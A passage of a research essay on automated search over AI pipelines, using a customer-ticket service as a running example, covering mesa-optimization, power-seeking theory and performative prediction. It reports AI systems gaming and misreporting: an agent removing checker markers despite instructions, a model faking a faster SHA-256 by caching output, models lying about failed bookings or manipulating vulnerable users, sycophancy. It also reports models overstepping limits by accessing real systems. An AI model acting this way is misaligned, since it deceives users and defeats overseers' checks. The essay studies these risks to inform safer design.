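The alternative to tuning a harness is to train the model's weights, which is usually much more expensive. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), GEPA's developers reported that their prompt optimizer beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by up to 20 points on six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. *p1* (2026), which introduces a rival prompt optimizer, found that GEPA performed about as well as the untuned model on reasoning problems and tended to memorize. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers tried to use GEPA to make a model endorse users' actions when a person would and not otherwise.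 After about 8,000 evaluations, it had found nothing better than the original instruction.

Weight training can also be a very small search. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weights, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the few numbers v₁ to vₖ, which set how far to move in each fixed direction. Updates smaller than a kilobyte often performed almost as well as full training, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. This is probably because large models already have most of the ability, so training only has to make them use it.

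A search this small also makes it easier to derive guarantees about new tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this with TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one number. The earlier formula for candidates fixed in advance gives a rough version of such a guarantee. If training adjusts 13 numbers of 16 bits each, it can reach at most 2²⁰⁸ candidates, all of which could be listed before training. With 10,000 training tasks, the formula gives an error of about 9 points for whichever candidate wins, without any held-out tasks. For a one-kilobyte update, the error would be 53 points.

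Like a held-out test, the guarantee doesn't cover exploits, and one number might be enough to make every reply slightly more discouraging.

### What a limit costs, and how to find out

How much of the gain a limit gives up thus depends on what the pipeline lacks. If a capable model already has the tools it needs, as on the terminal tasks, even a full search may find little improvement. If the model can produce the right answer but expresses it badly, changing the prompts can capture nearly all of the gain. If the pipeline can't reach the right information, it needs a new step, but often one that an engineer could approve in advance. Long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings are the only ones where there is good evidence that giving the optimizer broad freedom helps a lot, and that evidence comes from games.

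The ticket service probably belongs in the middle two groups. Its customers' problems are mostly familiar, so it would gain from clearer prompts and perhaps from access to a database of past orders. A company can grant that access itself, without letting a search choose which data the pipeline may read.

A direct test would run one optimizer under several caps:

1. Prompts only.
2. Prompts and memory.
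3. Prompts, memory and a list of approved modules.
4. Any code, under permissions that the search can't change.

Every search should use the same proposer and budget, and every finished pipeline should get the same amount of computing per task. Another comparison group should spend that computing on repeated attempts with the original pipeline. The researchers should repeat every search several times because FAPO's results depended so much on whether a run found the structural change.

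*OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses a suitable set of tests: the search tasks, held-out tasks from the same dataset, and, with no further tuning, datasets from other sources. Each test needs many tasks. If two pipelines get different results on a fifth of the tasks, a test with 34 tasks measures the gap between them to within about 15 points, and one with 500 tasks to within about 4. For a total gain of 10 points, even 500 tasks would give only a rough estimate of the share of that gain kept.

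The researchers should also count the exploits that each cap lets through. A company might give up three points of score to remove most of them, but it would have little reason to accept that loss if the exploits remained.

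## Whether selection on outcomes produces goal-pursuing systems

The more serious worry is that a search may select a pipeline that itself pursues the score and would replace a blocked exploit with another. Counting exploits would not settle whether this happens.

### How a search can select an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A person searched for a bottle cap design that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

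Like the bottle cap, the candidate with the hidden link is not itself an optimizer, but a candidate that drafts 100 replies and sends the one most likely to keep the ticket closed is. A search could easily add such a step. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the paper on the coding agent that rewrites itself, mentions generating three answers and choosing the best as an ordinary workflow.

An optimizer that arises this way has whatever objective did well during the search, and nobody specifies it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since both would earn the same training score. If later mazes have blue doors, an agent that learned to seek red will skillfully go to the wrong place. Similarly, a ticket service might come to pick replies that make customers say thank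 you, because tickets that ended in thanks tended to stay closed in testing. It could then keep writing to business customers, who rarely say thanks, until they do.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues from theory about when selection on outcomes is likely to produce a goal-pursuing system. Varied tasks make this more likely, because stored responses can't cover every case and a system that works out what to do can. A preference for simple systems also makes it more likely, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. Memory and larger models make such procedures easier to reach. A penalty on running time makes this less likely, because searching takes longer than following a rule.

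By the same argument, a cap on the length of a pipeline's prompts discourages memorized answers but may also favor one general instruction, such as "keep trying until the ticket stays closed", over many specific ones. The model inside the pipeline can already plan, so an instruction like that might be enough to make the whole system pursue a goal. However, an engineer can find such an instruction, or a loop that ranks 100 drafts, by reading the prompts and code, which is much easier than finding a search procedure inside a neural network.

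Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are poorly understood. They also assume that internal search leads to coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### What the power-seeking theorem covers

An optimizer would be more dangerous if most goals led it to keep its options open and resist being stopped. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that many selection rules, including quantilizers, have this kind of tendency.

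Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so an agent that takes the best outcome stays alive in the other four.

The general theorem compares a set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of it. Take any assignment of values to outcomes, and consider every way of rearranging those values. Then

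rearrangements that favor B ≥ n × rearrangements that favor A

The selection rule must be retargetable, which roughly means that swapping the values can change its choice from A to B. A rule that always picks death, whatever the values, isn't retargetable. Staying alive usually belongs to the larger set because it leaves more outcomes reachable than dying does.

For Pac-Man, the chance of staying alive works out as follows:

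| Selection rule | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Softmax | 100% | 99% | 1% | 67% |
| Random pick from the top two-thirds | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Take the worst outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Random outcome | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The average is the same in every row. In this example, averaged over all the goals it might have, a maximizer stays alive no more often than a rule that picks an outcome at random. The tendency to stay alive comes from how many outcomes there are in which the system survives, compared with those in which it doesn't, and heavier selection doesn't strengthen it.

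Greater ability strengthens the tendency to seek power, because an agent can choose only among outcomes it can reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game that rewards exploring a temple. An older learning algorithm never leaves the first room under any of the rewards they consider, while one that explores well can be redirected to treasure in other rooms. They speculate that better training methods will therefore produce agents that seek power under most rewards.

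The proof for quantilizers assumes that every outcome is equally likely under the base distribution, which limits what it means for pipelines. A quantilizer's safety comes from a base distribution in which harmful options are rare, so the proof doesn't show that a quantilizer with a well-chosen base distribution fails.

The theorem also counts all rearrangements of values equally, whereas a company chooses its score for a reason. Suppose a candidate can either keep customers' details when a ticket closes or delete them. Keeping them allows more later uses, so most scores defined over those uses would favor keeping them. But whether keeping them raises the share of tickets that stay closed depends on how customers behave, so it can't be determined by counting possible scores. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

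### Drexler's claim and its limit

Drexler expects optimization to have the opposite effect, because it removes whatever a bounded task doesn't need. Like the point about running time, this implies that compute-intensive search will disappear unless its benefits justify the compute.

The disagreement is about search that raises the score by more than its penalty. Suppose drafting 100 replies raises the ticket service's score by 0.05 and costs an extra $0.05 per ticket. At the earlier rate of half a point per dollar, the penalty is only 0.025, so the optimizer keeps the step. The task as scored includes modeling which words will discourage a customer, and pressure for efficiency would make the pipeline better at this modeling.

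Drexler concedes that coupled services might start to act like an agent. He thinks developers should notice risky architectures and avoid them, perhaps with help from AI analysis, and that this is easier than controlling a self-modifying agent. Automated search weakens this reply because it can try hundreds of architectures that no developer looks at.

Drexler also says that avoiding emergent agent-like behavior needs further study, both to guide the design of stable, reliable and transparent systems and to examine what sort of system could start to behave like a risky agent. Drexler sees a particularly difficult problem in people deliberately building adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. A company that tuned its ticket service on revenue would be moving toward building such an agent.

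### A search that selected score-seeking instructions

One search did arrive at explicit instructions to pursue a score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied long research tasks in which an automated verifier scores each submission from 0 to 1. They had Claude Opus 4.8 tune the harness around another model, LongCat-2.0, using three tasks about optimizing computer systems. Over four rounds, it changed only the opening instructions, some standing rules and a few hooks, which are small pieces of code that run at set moments. The resulting harness told the agent to do three things:

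- Identify what the verifier actually rewards.
- Attempt one larger structural change when the score stops improving.
- Protect the best verified version from late changes that make it worse.

After every five saved changes, a hook prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled. On one task, the agent then switched from refining Python code to writing in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

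Nobody wrote these instructions by hand, so the experiment shows that selection on outcomes can favor advice to study the grader. That advice can be harmless, because a careful engineer also reads the acceptance criteria, tries a new design when the old one stalls and keeps a working copy. The scores don't show whether the tuned agent exploited the verifier more often.

The pattern of gains suggests that the search found something fairly narrow. Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tuning tasks, by 0.06 on related tasks, and by 0.03 when the researchers moved the harness to GPT-5.5. Scores showed no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. A general ability to pursue scores should have helped on any task with a verifier to study, although these tests could have missed a small improvement.

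### AIDE²: selection with less hacking

Selection on outcomes can also coincide with less exploitation, as Srikanth and colleagues at Weco found when reward hacking fell during their 100-step search. Their system, AIDE², nests one search inside another. The inner agent works from a visible score, with a fixed dollar budget per task. The system then grades the agent's solutions on private data and averages the grades across tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. An outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far.

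Budgets are equal, so a rewrite can't win by using more resources. An inner agent also gains nothing from improving the visible score unless the improvement holds up on other data, because the grades are private.

The main run lasted eight days, and its seven accepted rewrites raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

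The test for reward hacking covered 38 combinations of GPU kernel and training program. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that improvement in real use, or crashed. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% midway and 32% at the end, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

The number of cases fell from 21 to 12, compared with 15 for the human-built agent. Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 and 15. It is less likely to explain the fall from 21 to 12, although combinations that share a kernel or a training program aren't fully independent.

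Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a fixed instruction in the final agent's prompts, which says that the model's score will depend on private data and that it should prefer robust, general approaches. The selection rule may also have contributed, because it favored agents whose visible gains held up on private data, and the kernel test measures something similar. The result is therefore better evidence for private grading than for selection on outcomes in general.

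The final agent also contained a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, and the researchers point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But this means an agent's code could affect the grading of its own work. A restriction on the design space should prevent this.

A single main run can show that selection on outcomes doesn't always increase hacking, but it can't show how often selection does increase it. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, and the reported hacking rates cover only agents from the main run. Any single run's outcome also depends on luck, because one falsely high grade can make a worse agent the starting point for the rest of the run.

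AIDE² can't show whether a search creates optimizers nobody asked for, because its agents were optimizers from the start. Hubinger and colleagues call this case, where optimizing is the assigned task, meta-optimization. But the experiment shows that selection can make an optimizer more general. On a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search, the original agent improved forecasts by 0.262 on the benchmark's scale and the final agent by 0.793, compared with 0.404 for the human-built agent.

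The theory of learned optimization would predict this contrast with the harness from Li and colleagues, because AIDE² selected on three varied families of task, while the other search used three tasks from one family. The systems differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. AIDE² also showed no sign of an accelerating loop. When the midway agent took over the outer search, three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent ran it.

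### A checker that stopped working

Hiding the grader doesn't always prevent hacking. In an experiment described in *Darwin Godel Machine*, a self-rewriting agent had to reduce tool-use hallucination, in which a model claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. The hidden checker relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever a tool ran. Version 114 removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and scored highly because the checker could no longer detect false claims. Version 96 scored 1.67 without hacking, and its ancestors had improved the logging so that false claims were easier to catch.

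We can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent was trying to evade the checker. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which could also describe an honest cleanup. But the developers had hidden the checker's code, and they found that hacking was more frequent when the agent could see it, which suggests that agents make some use of what they know about the checker.

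The selected version is like a bottle cap, which keeps water in without pursuing that as a goal. It scores well because its markers are missing, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would look for another way to score well if someone put them back.

### Seeking a score and keeping a goal

All these systems pursue a score within one task, because their developers told them to. A lasting goal would steer a pipeline toward the same outcome across many tasks, including tasks where nobody asked for that outcome. In the ticket service, an agent that tries five wordings to resolve one complaint is pursuing a score, whereas a service that uses this month's complaints to decide which customers to discourage next month has something closer to a lasting goal.

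The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues. Seven models each wrote down lessons from completed tasks and then attempted new tasks with access to those lessons. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded "semantic mocking" as a reusable technique. One of its next tasks was to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. The model computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it, and returned it during the timed test. Its best score appeared to rise by 0.620, but the function was no faster.

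A written memory thus carried an exploit from one task to another. A search that kept the highest-scoring memory would probably have kept this one.

Still, a tactic can persist without the system pursuing a goal. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 learned to store results for reuse, then spent six rounds doing this for inputs that rarely repeated, which only added work. A system steering by the outcome should have dropped the tactic sooner. Lessons also helped for ordinary reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing failed changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

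There is therefore little evidence that tuned pipelines acquire lasting goals. None of these experiments took a finished pipeline, removed its way of scoring well and watched what it did over many later tasks. The lack of such a test is not evidence that these goals don't arise.

### What measurement would decide the matter

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in single models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its relevant abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. This distinguishes a model that doesn't fully use its abilities from one that lacks them. Psychologists similarly time how long people persist with word puzzles, some of which have no solution.

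*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses an agent's behavior as it moves toward a goal on a grid it can see in full, and also probes the model's internal representations. The grids vary in size and number of obstacles, and some contain several goals to test how the agent handles intermediate and unstated ones.

Both methods start from a goal that the researchers supplied to one model. A measure for pipelines would have to detect a goal that nobody supplied and that may depend on several modules and a shared memory. Good performance in familiar conditions isn't enough to show that a system has such a goal, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

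The rough check for goal pursuit, which blocks the way a pipeline gets its score, could become a controlled experiment:

1. Run many searches that select on outcomes, and an equal number that accept working candidates at random. Use the same models, proposer, memory and budget for both.
2. Freeze each finished pipeline's code and prompts, and run it on a long series of simulated tickets.
3. Find its main way of scoring well and block it.
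4. Measure how much of the lost score it regains without any further search.
5. Repeat the test with the memory cleared after every ticket.

The result for each pipeline would be

recovery = (later score − score just after the block) ÷ (score before the block − score just after it)

Suppose one pipeline scores 0.93 with the hidden link and 0.80 when the company moves the link to the top. If it still scores 0.80 a month later, it has recovered none of the loss and was a bottle cap. If it has climbed back to 0.90, it has recovered about 77% of the loss. The researchers would then have to read its replies, because it might have started solving more problems or delaying answers to customers who complain.

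The comparison groups would show where the behavior comes from. If pipelines selected on outcomes recover much more than those accepted at random, selection is producing the structure. If both recover equally, the ability comes from the model or the shared setup, as the sceptics of search limits expect. If recovery disappears when the memory is cleared, the pipeline depends on what it carries between tickets; otherwise, it is finding a new way to score within each ticket.

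The number of searches matters more than the number of tickets, since each search yields only one pipeline. If one search in ten produced a pipeline with a lasting goal, a study of one search would miss this 90% of the time. A study of thirty searches would find at least one such pipeline about 96% of the time.

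## Selecting on frozen tests or on live results

A frozen test runs every candidate on the same stored tickets and resets everything afterwards, so a candidate's actions can't alter the next task. Live selection tries the candidates on real customers and keeps whichever gets the best results.

Suppose half of the ticket service's tickets describe simple problems, and 90% of those stay closed. The other half describe hard problems, and 60% of those stay closed, so the overall score is 75%. If a candidate drives away half of the customers who have hard problems, two-thirds of the remaining tickets are simple and the score rises to 80%, even though the service hasn't solved any more problems. The same candidate would still score 75% on stored tickets, because their mix of simple and hard problems is fixed.

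### The case for live results

No customer can reopen a stored ticket, so the company has to replace the real outcome with a model's or staff member's judgment of the reply, and that judgment can be wrong or go out of date. A long search can also overfit to a fixed set of tasks.

Meta ran into both problems with judgments while improving its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The judge for conversations with real users preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But in a week-long live trial, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and they used them 2.9% less. The offline results did contain a warning, because the judge preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations.

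The judges' accuracy also fell quickly on newer chats. One judge trained on ratings up to September 2024 picked the response that annotators preferred in 60.8% of interactive chats from the latest batch in its training period. On three later batches, the last from December, its accuracy was 50–51%, about the same as guessing.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that real users' feedback is harder to exploit than a learned reward model because it directly reflects what people prefer. In live tests, training on that feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on the reward model. The difference is small, and a recommender can also raise watch time by changing what viewers want. Meta's trials have the same weakness because they measured engagement.

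### How an outer loop finds the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a search comes to favor changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as the ticket service does when it drives away difficult customers. An algorithm that improves each answer separately may never learn that driving them away improves its performance, because it doesn't account for the effect of today's answer on next month's customers. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They found that adding an outer loop can reveal it, even if the performance measure stays the same.

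In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. The researchers wanted an agent that considered only the current round and therefore always defected, and ordinary training almost always produced one.

They then added population-based training, an outer loop much like a pipeline search. It trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. The outer loop compared agents only on their reward in the last round before each replacement, but agents that had cooperated in the previous round started the last one with a full point's advantage. Frequent replacement made cooperation more likely. Larger populations did too, because they more often contain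 an unusual agent to copy.

The same thing could happen in a live pipeline search. The drafter may treat every ticket separately, but the search compares candidates over weeks, so a candidate that drives away difficult customers early gets easier tickets later.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the results don't measure how strong they are in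 real services.

Their remedy was to rotate agents among copies of the environment, so that an agent that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next one. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. The ticket company could similarly reassign customers to candidates at random every week. Driving away difficult customers would then help all the candidates about equally. But rotation wouldn't remove the advantage of the hidden link, which benefits the candidate on the same ticket where it appears.

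### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a formal theory of this. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on case z. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

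In words, no other model would do better on the data that this model's use produces, so retraining on the latest data changes nothing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contrasts this with performative optimality. A performatively optimal model minimizes the same loss when each model θ is scored on z drawn from D(θ), the data that its own use would produce.

A company that keeps retuning its pipeline on recent stored tickets moves toward a stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learner converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable point can be bad for customers. Suppose the service predicts which customers won't write again and sends them curt replies. They give up, which makes the prediction come true, so retuning leaves the curt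 replies in place. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which methods for finding stable points maximize the loss.

A company that selects on live results is searching for the optimum instead, but a gain from changing customers counts as much as a gain from serving them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call the first mechanism steering and the second learning.

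### Language models trained on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

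In a therapy setting, the researchers set up the experiment so that only 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background, and it encouraged harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. A company that selects on live results therefore can't count on an ordinary frozen test to catch the harm afterwards.

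Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. The booking model stopped lying but talked more users out of booking. Harmful behavior also increased in other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. But the researchers simulated the users and chose how they would react, so the results show what training can exploit, not how often real users react that way.

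Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide evidence from real users, though not a replication. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot to get more heart reactions, which people give to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live trial, the most heavily optimized version raised the rate of hearts by 28%. But the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

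A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts, lost 4% in helpfulness and showed no obvious hacking. Selecting on live reactions alone would have favored the worse version. An unwanted goodbye does far less damage than the manipulation in the simulations, but this exploit worked on real users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

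Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

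The case counts against live selection, but it doesn't clearly favor frozen tests, which missed the problem too. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring real use for two days after the rollout, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. In this case, live results were more useful for detecting the problem than for deciding to launch. OpenAI now says it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when live trials look good.

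### How frozen a test is

A test with a fixed list of tasks isn't frozen if candidates can act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

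Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes earlier cybersecurity tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These tests involved single models, but a pipeline search might repeat such a test hundreds of times and keep whatever scored well.

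A simulated customer also makes a test less frozen, because a candidate can raise its score by talking the customer out of reopening the ticket, much as the booking model talked users out of their trips. Resetting the customer after each ticket stops the effect from carrying over to later tickets, but doesn't prevent it within a ticket.

### Middle courses

One compromise is to estimate live results from logged data. Suppose the current pipeline chooses at random between a short reply, which it sends to 80% of customers, and a long one. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the long reply, the company can look at the fifth of tickets that did. More generally, suppose the old pipeline took action a in situation x with probability p(a|x), and the candidate would take it with probability q(a|x). If r is the recorded outcome of each of n tickets, the estimated average outcome is

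(1/n) · Σ r · q(a|x)/p(a|x)

Each ticket with a long reply then counts five times, and the others don't count. The method requires that the old pipeline sometimes did what the candidate would do. That is realistic for a choice among a few help pages, but a new drafter prompt produces replies that aren't in the log. Any flaw in the outcome measure also carries over to the estimate. If replies with a buried link kept tickets closed in the past, the estimate will be higher for candidates that bury the link.

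Han and colleagues trained a model on the log to predict hearts for new replies. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with live results. Those versions hadn't been optimized for hearts, and the goodbyes became common only when the team trained a chatbot on the predictor's score. The predictor is therefore more trustworthy for checking a few finished candidates than for guiding a search. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether users come back, are harder to predict.

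The company could instead run the search on stored tickets and then give a few fixed candidates a short live trial, as Meta did. Choosing the better of two candidates supplies only one bit of selection, while choosing one from 1,000 supplies about 10. But 52 weekly trials, each starting from the last winner, would supply up to 52 bits. A one-week trial gives customers little time to change, but it also misses slow harms. The trial also needs a lot of traffic, because reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 tickets per version. If the hidden link reaches the trial, it will probably win.

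The most cautious option is to use live data to revise the test but never to pick the winner. If customers phone because they can't find the reopening link, the company adds a check for the link and reruns the search on the revised test. Nie and colleagues refreshed their test conversations from recent traffic and kept them separate from the training data, although they also used live trials to judge new versions. Revisions keep the test current, but as with module specifications, revising it until more tickets stay closed would mean selecting on live results again. The risk is lower if the people revising the test don't know how the candidates would score on the new version.

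### A comparison that would settle the matter

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares training on live feedback with training on a learned reward, but it evaluates both by how much people use the product. Researchers could test pipelines by running the same optimizer with the same budget on separate random groups of customers. One set of runs would select on frozen tickets, another on live results, and a third on frozen tickets that the company revises using live reports.

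They could then divide each winner's live gain into two parts. Let S(c, k) be the score of pipeline c with customers k, where 0 marks the original pipeline or customers and 1 marks those at the end of the search:

S(c₁, k₁) − S(c₀, k₀) = [S(c₁, k₀) − S(c₀, k₀)] + [S(c₁, k₁) − S(c₁, k₀)]

To measure the first part, the researchers would give the winner to customers who had used only the original service. The second part comes from changes in the customers. If the live score rises from 75% to 82% but the winner scores 77% with the original-service customers, two points come from the new pipeline and five from changes in the customers.

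The first part could still include the hidden link, which works on fresh customers immediately. The researchers would therefore also need an outcome that none of the searches selected on, such as whether customers say on the phone that their problem was solved. If live selection solves more problems by that measure, selecting on frozen tests gives up a real benefit. If live selection's advantage disappears, it probably came from steering customers or exploiting the score.

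The phone survey would have to be large. In the therapy simulation, as few as 2% of users were harmed, so a survey of 500 customers would reach only about 10 of them.
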